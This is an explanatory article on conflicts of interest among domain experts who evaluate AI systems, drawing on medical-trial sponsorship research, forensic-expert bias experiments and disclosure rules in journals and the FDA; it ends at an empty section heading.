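# Conflicts of interest among domain experts who evaluate AI systems

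## What counts as a conflict of interest, and what expert evaluators of AI do

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, regulators that oversee them and hospitals that buy them all need people who can tell whether a system's output is right, useless or dangerous. Judging output about a drug interaction, a laboratory protocol or a new proof in number theory requires domain experts, who are specialists in fields other than AI whose knowledge the test depends on. Many of these experts have ties to the industry they are judging. A developer may pay for their time, or they may own its shares or hope to work there. These ties can create a conflict of interest. Physicians and medical editors have debated the problem for decades, and researchers have repeatedly found that financial ties are associated with more favourable results in clinical trials. People who evaluate AI took up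 the problem much more recently.

Developers have their own reasons for bringing in outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions protection against blind spots and trust in the company's own evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that outside assessors can confirm a developer's safety claims, bring independent methods and supplement its expertise. An expert paid by the developer can still supply expertise, but the payment puts their independence in doubt.

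### Primary and secondary interests

In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, set out a widely used definition of a conflict of interest in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. Under this definition, professionals have a conflict of interest when their circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence their judgement or actions regarding a primary one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) repeats the definition in its guidance on reporting randomised trials.

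The primary interest is the purpose a professional accepts along with the role, such as the patient's welfare for a physician or valid research for a researcher. For someone evaluating an AI system, it is presumably an accurate account of what the system does, on behalf of everyone who will rely on that account. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or students. Most of these are respectable things to want. The committee considers them objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

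So the definition is about a risk. A physician who owns shares in a company and grades its chatbot's answers with complete fairness still has a conflict of interest. If she sells the shares, she no longer has that conflict, though her character hasn't changed. If she skews her grades to protect the share price, the committee would call that a different kind of offence, possibly scientific misconduct, which needs different procedures. Hopewell and colleagues likewise separate the risk of influence from actual wrongdoing. People still take offence at the term, and some institutions have switched to milder phrases such as "relationships with industry". The committee disliked the change because the milder phrases hide the risk.

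An expert might object that they should be judged on their work, not on the shares they own. The committee gave two answers. The first was that nobody can reliably reconstruct a person's motives from hundreds of small decisions, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. The second was that the people who depend on the work often can't assess it, or can do so only after the damage is done. The objection is stronger in the parts of AI evaluation where others can check the work. Other mathematicians can check a published answer key, but a biologist's tests of hazardous knowledge are harder to check because there may be good reasons not to publish the questions and answers.

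Authorities disagree about whether to distinguish perceived conflicts of interest from actual ones. *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), treats the two as equally important because either can erode trust in science. The National Academies committee rejected the distinction. If a conflict consists in the circumstances, it exists as soon as they do, and a separate category of "perceived" conflicts mostly invites accusations from people who don't know the facts. The committee's approach is easier to apply because it relies on circumstances, which an outsider can check, rather than on suspicions.

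Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee proposed three questions for judging how likely undue influence is: how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the professional has. It proposed three more for judging the possible harm: how important the primary interest is, how broad the consequences are, and how accountable the professional is to others. A single modest fee for grading fifty chatbot answers about sore throats is a mild conflict by nearly all of these criteria, while owning shares in a small company whose value depends on the evaluator's own report is a severe one.

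Some hard choices in this work are conflicts between duties, not conflicts of interest. A biologist who discovers that a model gives out dangerous instructions may have a duty to give the public a full account and also a duty not to spread the instructions. This is what the committee called a conflict of obligation, because either duty could reasonably come first.

### The roles experts fill

Domain experts turn up in AI evaluation in at least six roles.

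- A red teamer deliberately tries to make a system fail or behave harmfully, in order to find its weaknesses. An OpenAI manager quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) distinguished the company's network of outside red teamers from the assessors it brings in for expertise on a particular subject.
- A question writer composes items for a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and often supplies the reference answers too.
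- A grader reads what the system produced and scores it against a reference answer or written criteria.
- A clinical validator, typically a physician, works on a validation study, which measures how well a medical AI product performs on patients or patient data.
- A member of a review panel advises a regulator, journal, hospital or company on what the evidence supports. Medicine has close relatives of this role. Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, expect the protocol of a randomised trial to report the conflicts of steering committee members and to state whether the committee monitoring the data is independent of the sponsor.
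- An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to non-public systems and data. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe access comparable to an employee's, covering internal systems, staff and documents.

Red teamers, question writers and graders all contribute to capability evaluations, meaning tests of what a system can do, dangerous things included.

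These people don't have equal power over the result. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the authority to contribute tasks, data or languages from the authority to set the framework, which means deciding what counts as harm, which metrics and automated scorers to use, and how to analyse the results. Their example is a 2025 international exercise that tested AI agents. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the scoring used the lead's instruments. Someone with a tie to a developer can tilt the whole test by setting the framework, but only some questions by writing them. So a developer can recruit experts with no ties and still not get an independent evaluation. Adan and colleagues say that independent evaluators must be able to use their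 own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure.

### Kinds of tie

A financial tie is pay, equity (shares, options or other ownership), grants, royalties or other money linking an expert to a company with a stake in the result. The table also includes ties that involve no payment to the expert.

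| Tie | What it can look like in AI evaluation | Could the expert end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | A developer pays a physician by the hour to grade answers | Yes, by declining the work |
| Equity | A red teamer owns shares or options in the developer | Usually, by selling; harder if the company is private |
| Research grants | A developer funds the expert's laboratory | Yes, at a cost to the laboratory |
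| Past or prospective employment | An evaluator judges former colleagues, or hopes to join them | Not the past; the hope, perhaps |
| Free computing | A developer donates credits for running its models | Only with another source of computing |
| Access dependence | An evaluator relies on the developer's permission to see its models, now and in future | No, because the developer controls access |
| A funder's own investments | The foundation paying for a test holds shares in the developer | No, though the expert could find another funder |
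| Non-financial commitments | An expert has argued for years that advanced AI is, or is not, a grave danger | No |

The size of a payment alone is a poor guide to whether it creates a conflict of interest. A fee that would be trivial to a large auditing firm might keep a five-person non-profit open. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes assessor organisations so small that regular contracts from one AI company can leave them dependent on it. It also raises concerns about bonuses linked to a company's financial performance. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff.

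Free computing is easy to overlook as a conflict of interest because no one is paid. Adan and colleagues give the example of Uhura, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, whose creators tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with the help of free credits from OpenAI. Dependence on access can have a similar effect, because evaluators may worry that an unwelcome finding would hurt their next request for access.

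Ties to developers are common partly because few people have the relevant expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced systems hold equity in the companies that build them. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would be impractical and undesirable.

Strong views about AI risk are the hardest item to classify. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue that beliefs, training and schools of thought are interests that every researcher has. They warn that if these count as conflicts, conflicts will seem so pervasive that people will give up on doing more than disclosing them. They offer three rules of thumb for telling a conflict from an interest. A conflict is something a person could in theory eliminate, as an investigator can by selling shares.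 It pushes judgement in a consistent direction. Its effects can also spread well beyond one person, as a sponsor's money can influence a whole field. Friendships and marriages may still count as conflicts, since an institution can change who supervises or reviews whom.

Others define conflicts of interest more broadly. The ICMJE includes intellectual beliefs among possible conflicts, and *Understanding “interests”* (2025) treats religious, political and personal beliefs as potentially problematic for physicians and researchers.

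A biologist who has spent ten years warning about engineered pandemics can't sell that conviction, so by the first rule it is not a conflict of interest. The rule about direction is less clear. Bero and Grundy hold that the bias from personal interests is unpredictable, since people seek academic glory on both sides of a debate, but it is often easy to guess which way one known person leans. The leanings may not cancel out across a group either. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, worry that evaluators and developers' employees share social networks and similar ideas about AI risk. Their standard, that evaluators may have views provided the views don't settle the finding in advance, seems about right. Bero and Grundy's remedy of seating people with opposing opinions on the same panel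 suits this problem better than exclusion would, because a rule against opinions would remove most of the people who know the subject.

### Five points where judgement enters

An expert's tie to a developer could influence an evaluation's result even if no one lies. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether its new model would give an untrained person dangerous help in biology. It hires a biologist to find out, pays her well and mentions that there will be another model to test in the spring.

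She first chooses a task. She could ask the model textbook questions, or she could test whether it can explain why an experiment failed, which normally takes lab experience. A model might do well on one task and badly on the other, so she has to decide which to use as the measure of "dangerous help".

The expert also chooses how much effort to spend. If the model refuses her first request, she can write down the refusal and move on, or she can spend two weeks rewording the request, splitting it into parts and giving the model access to tools. Finding nothing after an afternoon is much weaker evidence than finding nothing after two weeks, though a report may describe both as "no dangerous help found". OpenAI has acknowledged that effort matters. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and its *Helping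 build shared standards for advanced AI* calls on assessors to disclose the tools the system had, how they drew out its abilities and the resources available to them.

Somebody must also set a pass threshold. Suppose there are 50 tasks, and the developer and the biologist agree to classify the model as dangerous if at least 60% of its answers, or 30, would give real help. She reads the answers and finds 26 that clearly would, 17 that clearly would not and 7 that are arguable. The model will count as dangerous if she decides that at least four of the arguable answers would help. With a threshold of 50%, it would count as dangerous however she judged those seven, and with a threshold of 70%, it would not count as dangerous even if she decided that all seven would help.

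She still has to grade the seven answers that are mostly complete but leave a gap that a determined person might or might not close. The model scores 52% and passes if she counts none of them, but scores 66% and fails if she counts all seven. Counting four is enough to make it fail, and a competent biologist could defend either grade for each answer.

Finally, she chooses how to word the conclusion. If she counted none of the seven, she can truthfully write either that the model stayed below the agreed danger threshold or that it gave dangerous help on more than half of the tasks. A minister or journalist who read only the first statement would have a very different idea of the model from one who read only the second.

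Kalkar and colleagues write that bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present results, even when nobody intends it. The National Academies committee found similar openings for bias in drug research, where a trial's lead investigator helps decide which patients are eligible, how to determine the end points, whether to attribute an adverse event to the treatment, which statistics to use and how to report the results. The committee also observed that standard methods leave less room for improper influence when researchers follow them closely. In AI evaluation, the expert often controls only some of the five points. If the developer picked the tasks and the threshold, the biologist's tie matters mainly for effort, grading and wording, while the developer's own interest matters for the tasks and the threshold.

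### Disclosure, recusal and structural safeguards

Disclosure means telling readers or decision-makers about a tie without removing it. The ICMJE's rationale is that readers must be able to judge for themselves whether a relationship is relevant to a paper, which they can't do if they don't know about it.

Recusal means keeping a person with a tie out of a particular judgement or vote. Kalkar and colleagues would apply it to anyone who holds direct equity in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar only lead auditors from holding such equity and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

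A structural safeguard is a rule that changes who selects, pays or controls the evaluator, so that the tie does not arise or cannot affect the result. Kalkar and colleagues propose, for instance, a separately governed fund that would collect money from AI companies and choose, assign and pay the evaluators. The biologist would still get her fee, but the developer would have no say in whether she tests the next model in the spring.

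## Financial ties and favourable results in clinical trials

The value of these safeguards depends on how much financial ties change findings. Medicine has the best evidence on this because there are thousands of drug trials, they follow similar designs, and their reports usually name the funders. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have compared trial results by funding source.

### Trials that companies sponsor

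Andreas Lundh and four colleagues collected 75 papers for *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Each paper compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the total number of trials at more than 8,000.

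| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
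| Blinding is satisfactory | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio is the share of one group with a given outcome divided by the share of the other group with that outcome. If 50 of 100 studies with other funding had favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship might make a large difference or none.

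Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the industry-sponsored studies were less rigorous. They found no difference in how researchers generated the random sequence, whether they concealed the next patient's assignment, how many patients they lost track of or whether they reported outcomes selectively. The industry-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. So a company's trial can pass the standard checks and still be more likely to favour the company. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the checks miss some kind of industry bias. Another possibility is that the companies' products were better. The researchers couldn't tell, because they didn't compare trials of the same drug against the same rival under different funders.

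More recently, Hopewell and colleagues cited a review of eight studies in which industry-funded trials exaggerated treatment effects by 5% on average (interval −6% to 15%), so the difference could be due to chance. In trials with a high risk of influence by the industry funder, the exaggeration was 12% (interval 3% to 19%). This suggests that control over the trial may matter more than the source of the money, though Hopewell and colleagues call the question unresolved. Funders often have some control. In a survey of authors from 200 trials that companies had fully funded, the company had helped design 87% of the trials, analyse the data in 73% and report the results of 87%.

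### Investigators whom companies pay personally

Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, looked at money that goes to investigators themselves. Their random sample of drug trials published in leading clinical journals in 2013 contained 190 papers describing 195 trials. They treated the first and last authors as the principal investigators, and counted consulting and speaking fees, travel, employment, shares and related patents as ties to the drug's manufacturer. They left out research grants, which go to institutions and may never reach the physician in charge.

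Of the 397 investigators, 58% had a financial tie. Most commonly, they had received consulting or advisory payments (39% of all investigators), and 10% of all investigators owned stock. Ahn and colleagues called a trial positive if its results supported the hypothesis about the drug's main effect.

| | Positive trials | Negative trials | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one investigator had a tie | 103 | 29 | 78% |
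| No investigator had a tie | 33 | 30 | 52% |

After adjusting for industry funding, the team reported an odds ratio of 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 7.7. It is easy to misread this as meaning that trials with ties were three and a half times as likely to be positive. Odds are the number of positive trials divided by the number of negative ones, so the ratio has to go through three steps to become a percentage:

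1. Among trials without ties, the odds were 33 ÷ 30 = 1.10.
2. Multiplying by the odds ratio gives the odds for trials with ties: 1.10 × 3.57 = 3.93.
3. Odds of 3.93 correspond to a share of 3.93 ÷ (1 + 3.93) = 0.80, or 80%.

The estimated share of positive results is therefore 80% for trials with financial ties and 52% for trials without them, which makes positive results about one and a half times as likely. The confidence interval for the 80% runs from 65% to 89%. These figures are approximate, because the 52% is a raw share while the odds ratio compares trials with similar funding. The same odds ratio would mean a much smaller gap if 90% of trials without ties had been positive, since the share for trials with ties would then be 97%.

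The association barely changed when the team also adjusted for the trial's phase, size, comparator and other features (odds ratio 3.37). Personal ties are harder to separate from company funding because the two usually occur together. In 84% of industry-funded trials, an investigator had a tie, compared with 31% of other trials. Among trials without industry funding, the odds ratio for ties that investigators had disclosed was 2.53, but the interval, from 0.42 to 15, was too wide to show whether these ties were associated with favourable results.

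Surprisingly, industry funding itself was not associated with favourable results once the team had taken personal ties into account. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, reported that Lundh thought this was hard to interpret because Ahn and colleagues had put trials with any industry funding into one category, whether or not the company ran them. The evidence on personal ties is thinner than the evidence on sponsorship, and Lundh and Bero (2017) add in *The ties that bind*, their editorial on the study, that earlier research on trial authors' ties had produced conflicting results.

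### How a result can tilt without fabrication

Some influence is deliberate. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which 15.5% of 3,247 US scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health admitted changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder. But bias can also be unintentional, and *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Boyd and Bero, 2006) lists the decision whether to publish as one point where it can enter. There are at least five ways to bias a result using only genuine data.

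A drug can easily beat a placebo or a poor rival, but doctors need to know whether it works better than what they already prescribe. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003) gave inappropriate comparison treatments as one explanation for sponsors' good results. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom confirmed that makers of psychiatric drugs tend to test them against weaker competitors. An AI developer could get the same advantage by comparing its new medical chatbot with last year's rival models, or with physicians who aren't allowed to look anything up.

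**Doses.** A trial can favour a drug by giving patients too little of its rival to work, or so much that side effects increase. Dosing doesn't seem to explain the pattern in psychiatry, where Oostrom found that trials of the same two drugs used similar doses regardless of who paid for them. In an AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to a dose is the number of attempts, the computing time and the tools that each model gets.

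A researcher who chooses a trial's main endpoint after seeing the results can make a useless drug look effective. An endpoint is an outcome that the trial measures, such as survival or a score on a depression scale. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing on any one endpoint, it has a 23% chance of passing on at least one of five independent endpoints, and the researcher can then report that one as the main result. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore expect a trial's protocol to specify its outcomes in advance, down to the measurement and the time point. An AI evaluator has the same freedom if she scores a model on accuracy, completeness and safety, then decides which score to emphasise.

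Oostrom found that selective publication was the main reason psychiatric drugs look better when their makers sponsor the trials. A trial was more likely to be published if the manufacturer's drug did well, and this pattern was weaker for drugs without a sponsor in the trial. Adding unpublished trials to the data removed most of the sponsor's advantage. If an AI developer commissioned ten outside evaluations and released only the six most flattering, the published results would mislead the public even if all ten evaluators had been impartial. Screening the evaluators for conflicts of interest would not prevent this.

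**Wording.** The Cochrane review found that the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed less often with the studies' own results. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of other trials, may show a similar pattern. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40% of industry-supported papers recommended the experimental drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but an earlier comparison by the same researchers, which matched papers closely by drug and disease, did find a significant one. In AI evaluation, the counterpart is the biologist's choice between two true summaries of the same 52% score.

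### Experts told which side had hired them

Comparisons of trials can't isolate how a financial tie affects one person's judgement. The best experiment on this comes from the courts, where forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assess how dangerous an offender is, often for pay from one side. Experts for the prosecution tend to give higher risk scores than experts for the defence. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) gives two possible explanations: lawyers may choose experts who already favour their side, or experts may come to favour whichever side hires them. Only an experiment that assigns experts to sides at random can separate these explanations.

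Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered practising experts free training on two risk-assessment instruments, on condition that they came back a few weeks later to score real-looking case files at $100 each. When the experts returned, a lawyer talked to each of them for about 15 minutes. He told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defence. All 108 experts scored the same offenders. There was no actual case, but only four of the experts guessed this.

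The clearest gap was on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which asks the assessor to rate an offender's psychopathic traits. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In research settings, two assessors of the same person score within two points of each other 92% of the time. The researchers then paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs, whereas ordinary measurement error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The usual cut-off for a dangerous score is 30, so a six-point difference can move an offender across it.

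Murrie and colleagues report effect sizes of up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect that large means the average prosecution expert gives a higher score than about 80% of defence experts. The gap was smaller on the Static-99, which is more standardised. This fits the National Academies committee's view that standard methods leave less room for improper influence, and it is a reason to give people who grade AI output detailed criteria.

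The experiment measures the combined effect of believing that one works for a particular side and hearing a short talk from that side's lawyer. It doesn't measure the effect of a larger fee, because both groups received the same pay. An AI developer could influence its graders in the same way even if it pays them a flat rate, whatever they find.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not everyone in the study showed bias. But the experts were poor judges of who was vulnerable. When the researchers sent them the results, "basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," Murrie told Pacific Standard. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected veterans.

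Later experiments have been less consistent. Arbiyah and colleagues (2023), in *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements*, describe three earlier experiments in which students judged a child's allegations of abuse. Students who had received a letter from a defence lawyer found the allegations less reliable than did those who had heard from the prosecutor. Arbiyah's team gave similar letters to 205 students and detected no such effect.

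Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly told 159 psychologists and psychology students that the defence, the prosecution's side or the court had retained them. Their ratings of a witness's credibility did not differ significantly, but people on the defence side gave more weight to evidence that undermined the witness. A structured method for weighing rival explanations didn't help. Many participants in these later experiments were students working on a mock case, whereas Murrie's were professionals who believed that real offenders' futures were at stake, so the 2013 result is probably better evidence about working experts. The German finding is still relevant to AI evaluation, because an evaluator can slant a report's account of the evidence without changing the overall score.

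Bias can also come from which experts agree to work for each side. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Most (68%) would take capital cases from the defence, the prosecution or the court. But 9% would work for the defence and never for the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work for the prosecution and refuse the defence. Experts may therefore favour one side before anyone hires them, and become more biased after they are hired.

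### Do ties cause the favourable results?

Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes an analysis, led by Florence Bourgeois, in which 85% of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, compared with 50% of government-funded ones. The gap probably overstates the effect of industry funding, because the industry trials tended to come at later stages of testing, when more is known about whether a drug works. Companies have good reasons to sponsor trials that are likely to succeed, and by the time a drug reaches a large trial, its maker has usually seen earlier data and dropped the drugs that failed.

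Differences in what the trials compare can also explain part of the gap between industry-funded and other trials. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of industry-funded trials were positive, against 67% of the rest. The gap was smaller both among trials that compared the treatment with another active treatment (85% against 71%) and among those that used a placebo or no comparator (89% against 80%), and neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant. However, only 37 trials had no declared industry funding, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

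The same doubt applies to investigators. A company that wants a well-run trial will look for physicians who know the disease, recruit suitable patients and keep them in the study. Their trials might detect a real benefit that a less careful team would miss. Ahn and colleagues could adjust for a trial's size and phase, but not for how promising the drug looked beforehand or how good the investigator was. Salomeh Keyhani, the study's senior author, said in Wood's *Conflicting Results* that it shows an association and doesn't prove cause and effect, but she also thought it would be "naive to think financial ties have no impact on an investigator."

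A company's drug may do well in the trials it funds because the drug is better. To account for this, Oostrom compared trials of the same two drugs with different funders. In the 1990s and 2000s, for example, the drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective in 12 of those trials, and in one of the three trials with other funding.

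Another antidepressant, paroxetine, shows how the calculation works. In trials that its maker sponsored, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% on placebo, a benefit of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, a benefit of two points. The estimated effect of sponsorship is the difference between the two benefits, or 14 points.

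Oostrom found that across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was the sponsor. Oostrom confirmed that companies choose to test better drugs, but that can't explain the result because the comparison holds the drugs constant. The effect shrank by only 15% when Oostrom kept just the trials that took place after the drug's approval, so the drug's age doesn't explain most of it.

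Investigators' skill also can't easily explain why the favoured drug changes with the sponsor. A more skilful team should be better at finding out which of two drugs works, whichever company is paying. Yet the sponsorship effect was larger, at 83%, when Oostrom compared industry-funded trials only with one another. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of trials of a class of diabetes drugs, likewise found less favourable results when a competitor was the sponsor.

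Oostrom's result comes mainly from the antidepressant trials. The antipsychotic trials are inconclusive on their own, and sponsors may differ in ways that the data don't record. Even so, this is good evidence that sponsorship changes the published record, mostly by affecting which trials get into it. It doesn't show that a consulting fee changes how a physician runs a trial. The evidence for that is the association Ahn found and Murrie's experiment, which was in a different profession.

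### The argument over conflict rules

In 2015, Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and correspondent for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published three articles there that became a focus for critics of conflict rules. She argued that a few notorious scandals had led people to distrust all work with industry, that researchers knew little about whether ties to industry harmed patients, and that strict rules could keep knowledgeable people away from useful work. Three former senior editors of the journal, Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, objected in the *BMJ*. They thought doctors and patients need independent journals, and pointed out that society already expects judges to step aside from cases where they have a financial stake.

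Boyd and Bero mention critics who consider even disclosure unnecessary and think it can taint the reputations of good researchers. The drug industry has questioned how widely the findings apply. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Financial ties between researchers and the pharmaceutical industry might distort clinical trial results*, Jacintha Sivarajah of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry observed that 43% of Ahn's investigators worked in the United States, and that British funding for trials goes to organisations, not individuals. Her point about geography is fair, but her point about funding is weaker because Ahn and colleagues deliberately excluded money paid to institutions.

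Rosenbaum was right that evidence of a skewed literature is not evidence that patients were harmed. Oostrom has since roughly estimated that if decision-makers properly discounted sponsored results, approvals of psychiatric drugs would fall by about 10% and prescriptions by 8–18%. This estimate does not measure how many people were harmed, and some of the prescriptions avoided may have helped patients.

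Oostrom's work also gives the critics a better argument than they had in 2015. If most of the distortion comes from unpublished trials, making companies register trials in advance should do more good than banning physicians who receive consulting fees. The sponsorship effect was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require registration, though other research practices were changing at the same time.

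The critics' case is weaker if they want to rely on experts' own sense of fairness. Murrie's participants couldn't tell who was vulnerable, and Boyd and Bero similarly found that medical investigators recognise the general risks of conflicts of interest but not the risks to themselves.

Ahn and colleagues considered barring people with ties from trials, as some other professions do, but doubted this was practical when so many academic investigators work with drug companies. They suggested bringing back independent statistical analysis for major trials, which journals had once required but largely abandoned, and requiring researchers to publish their data. A company could then still hire the investigator it wanted, but others could check the analysis.

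## Disclosure and recusal in medical journals and FDA advisory committees

Medicine rarely bars people with financial ties from research. Medical journals rely mainly on disclosure, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, also recuses some of its outside advisers. Researchers have studied both approaches, and their findings don't fully support either side of the debate over conflict rules.

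### What authors must disclose

The ICMJE introduced a common disclosure form in 2009. The editorial that announced it, *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals*, asks authors for four kinds of information:

- commercial support for the work itself, for as long as the work lasted
- ties to companies with an interest in the general subject, going back 36 months before submission
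- similar financial ties of a spouse or of children under 18
- non-financial associations that may be relevant

The 36 months are the look-back period, or how far into the past a disclosure rule reaches. There is no minimum amount. The previous version of the ICMJE form (2020) required authors to list financial relationships "regardless of amount". So a physician who earned $200 from a drug company two years before submitting a paper on its drug has to list the fee, while one whose $200,000 consultancy ended four years before submission may not have to.

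According to its website, the ICMJE last updated its disclosure form in February 2021. Journal Metrics, a blog about publishing, describes the version in use in 2026 as still covering 36 months. *Editors and Authors of Medical Journals Should Be Mindful of the New ICMJE Form* (Teixeira da Silva and Daly, 2023) drew attention to journals that were still using the old form.

The ICMJE is stricter with people who judge manuscripts than with people who write them. It says peer reviewers should turn down a manuscript if they might be biased, and editors who make final decisions should step aside when they have a relevant tie. Authors with ties can still publish, though the ICMJE treats deliberate failure to disclose as misconduct. Papers should also explain what the funder did in the design, analysis and writing, and whether the authors had access to the data. If control over a trial matters more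 than the source of its money, these details are at least as useful as the list of payments.

### Employers and the public register

Researchers with grants from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, must also disclose their interests to the university or hospital that employs them. In 2006, Boyd and Bero gave the disclosure threshold as $10,000 a year or 5% of a company's equity. A 2011 revision lowered it to $5,000 for the past year's payments and the value of any shares combined. Researchers must disclose any equity in a private company, whatever its value.

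The employer then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, it must write a management plan and report the conflict to the funder. The plan might require the researcher to disclose the tie in publications, accept an independent monitor, leave part of the work to others or sell the shares. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires researchers to eliminate some conflicts but often allows them to keep the interest and continue the work under such a plan. This system, unlike a journal's form, has someone other than the researcher judge the tie, but that person works for an institution that may want the grant.

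Journals and employers depend on researchers to report their own ties. Open Payments, a US government register, offers an independent check. As *Industry payments to physician journal editors* explains, makers of drugs and devices must report their payments to physicians and teaching hospitals or risk large fines, and the public can search data going back to August 2013. Because the companies do the reporting, the register lists payments even if a physician forgets or avoids disclosing them. Congress later added some other clinicians, such as nurse practitioners. But the register contains little about biologists with no clinical licence, or about fees from software companies that make no medical products.

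### What authors leave out

Several teams have compared authors' disclosures with the payments that companies reported. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* did this for 683 authors who presented at a surgical society's meetings in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 165 had what the researchers classed as a significant potential conflict, and 82 of the 165, about half, hadn't disclosed it. The study describes 88% of all authors as having disclosed appropriately, but that figure includes those with nothing significant to disclose. Many who disclosed something also gave an incomplete list. Among authors with significant ties, 45% had a company-reported payment from a company missing from their slide.

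*Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* found almost the same split. Of 73 authors with significant ties, 36 had disclosed them and 37 had not. The median sum was about $30,000 in both groups, so authors weren't just leaving out small payments.

Both studies excluded more than half of the presenting authors, and authors may take less care with a conference slide than with a journal's disclosure form. Still, older studies of publications found similar problems. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* describes one in which 50% of publications related to a device company's payments did not disclose them. In another, authors of conference abstracts omitted 21% of payments directly related to their topic and 50% of those indirectly related. That difference suggests many authors leave out a payment because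 they consider it irrelevant, a judgement the ICMJE wants readers to make.

Comparing physicians' disclosures with Open Payments records isn't always straightforward. *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting*, a study of orthopaedic surgeons, had to exclude paid employment and unpaid consulting because Open Payments has no matching categories. A surgeon could therefore have a close relationship with a company that neither Open Payments nor a study like this would reveal.

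### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

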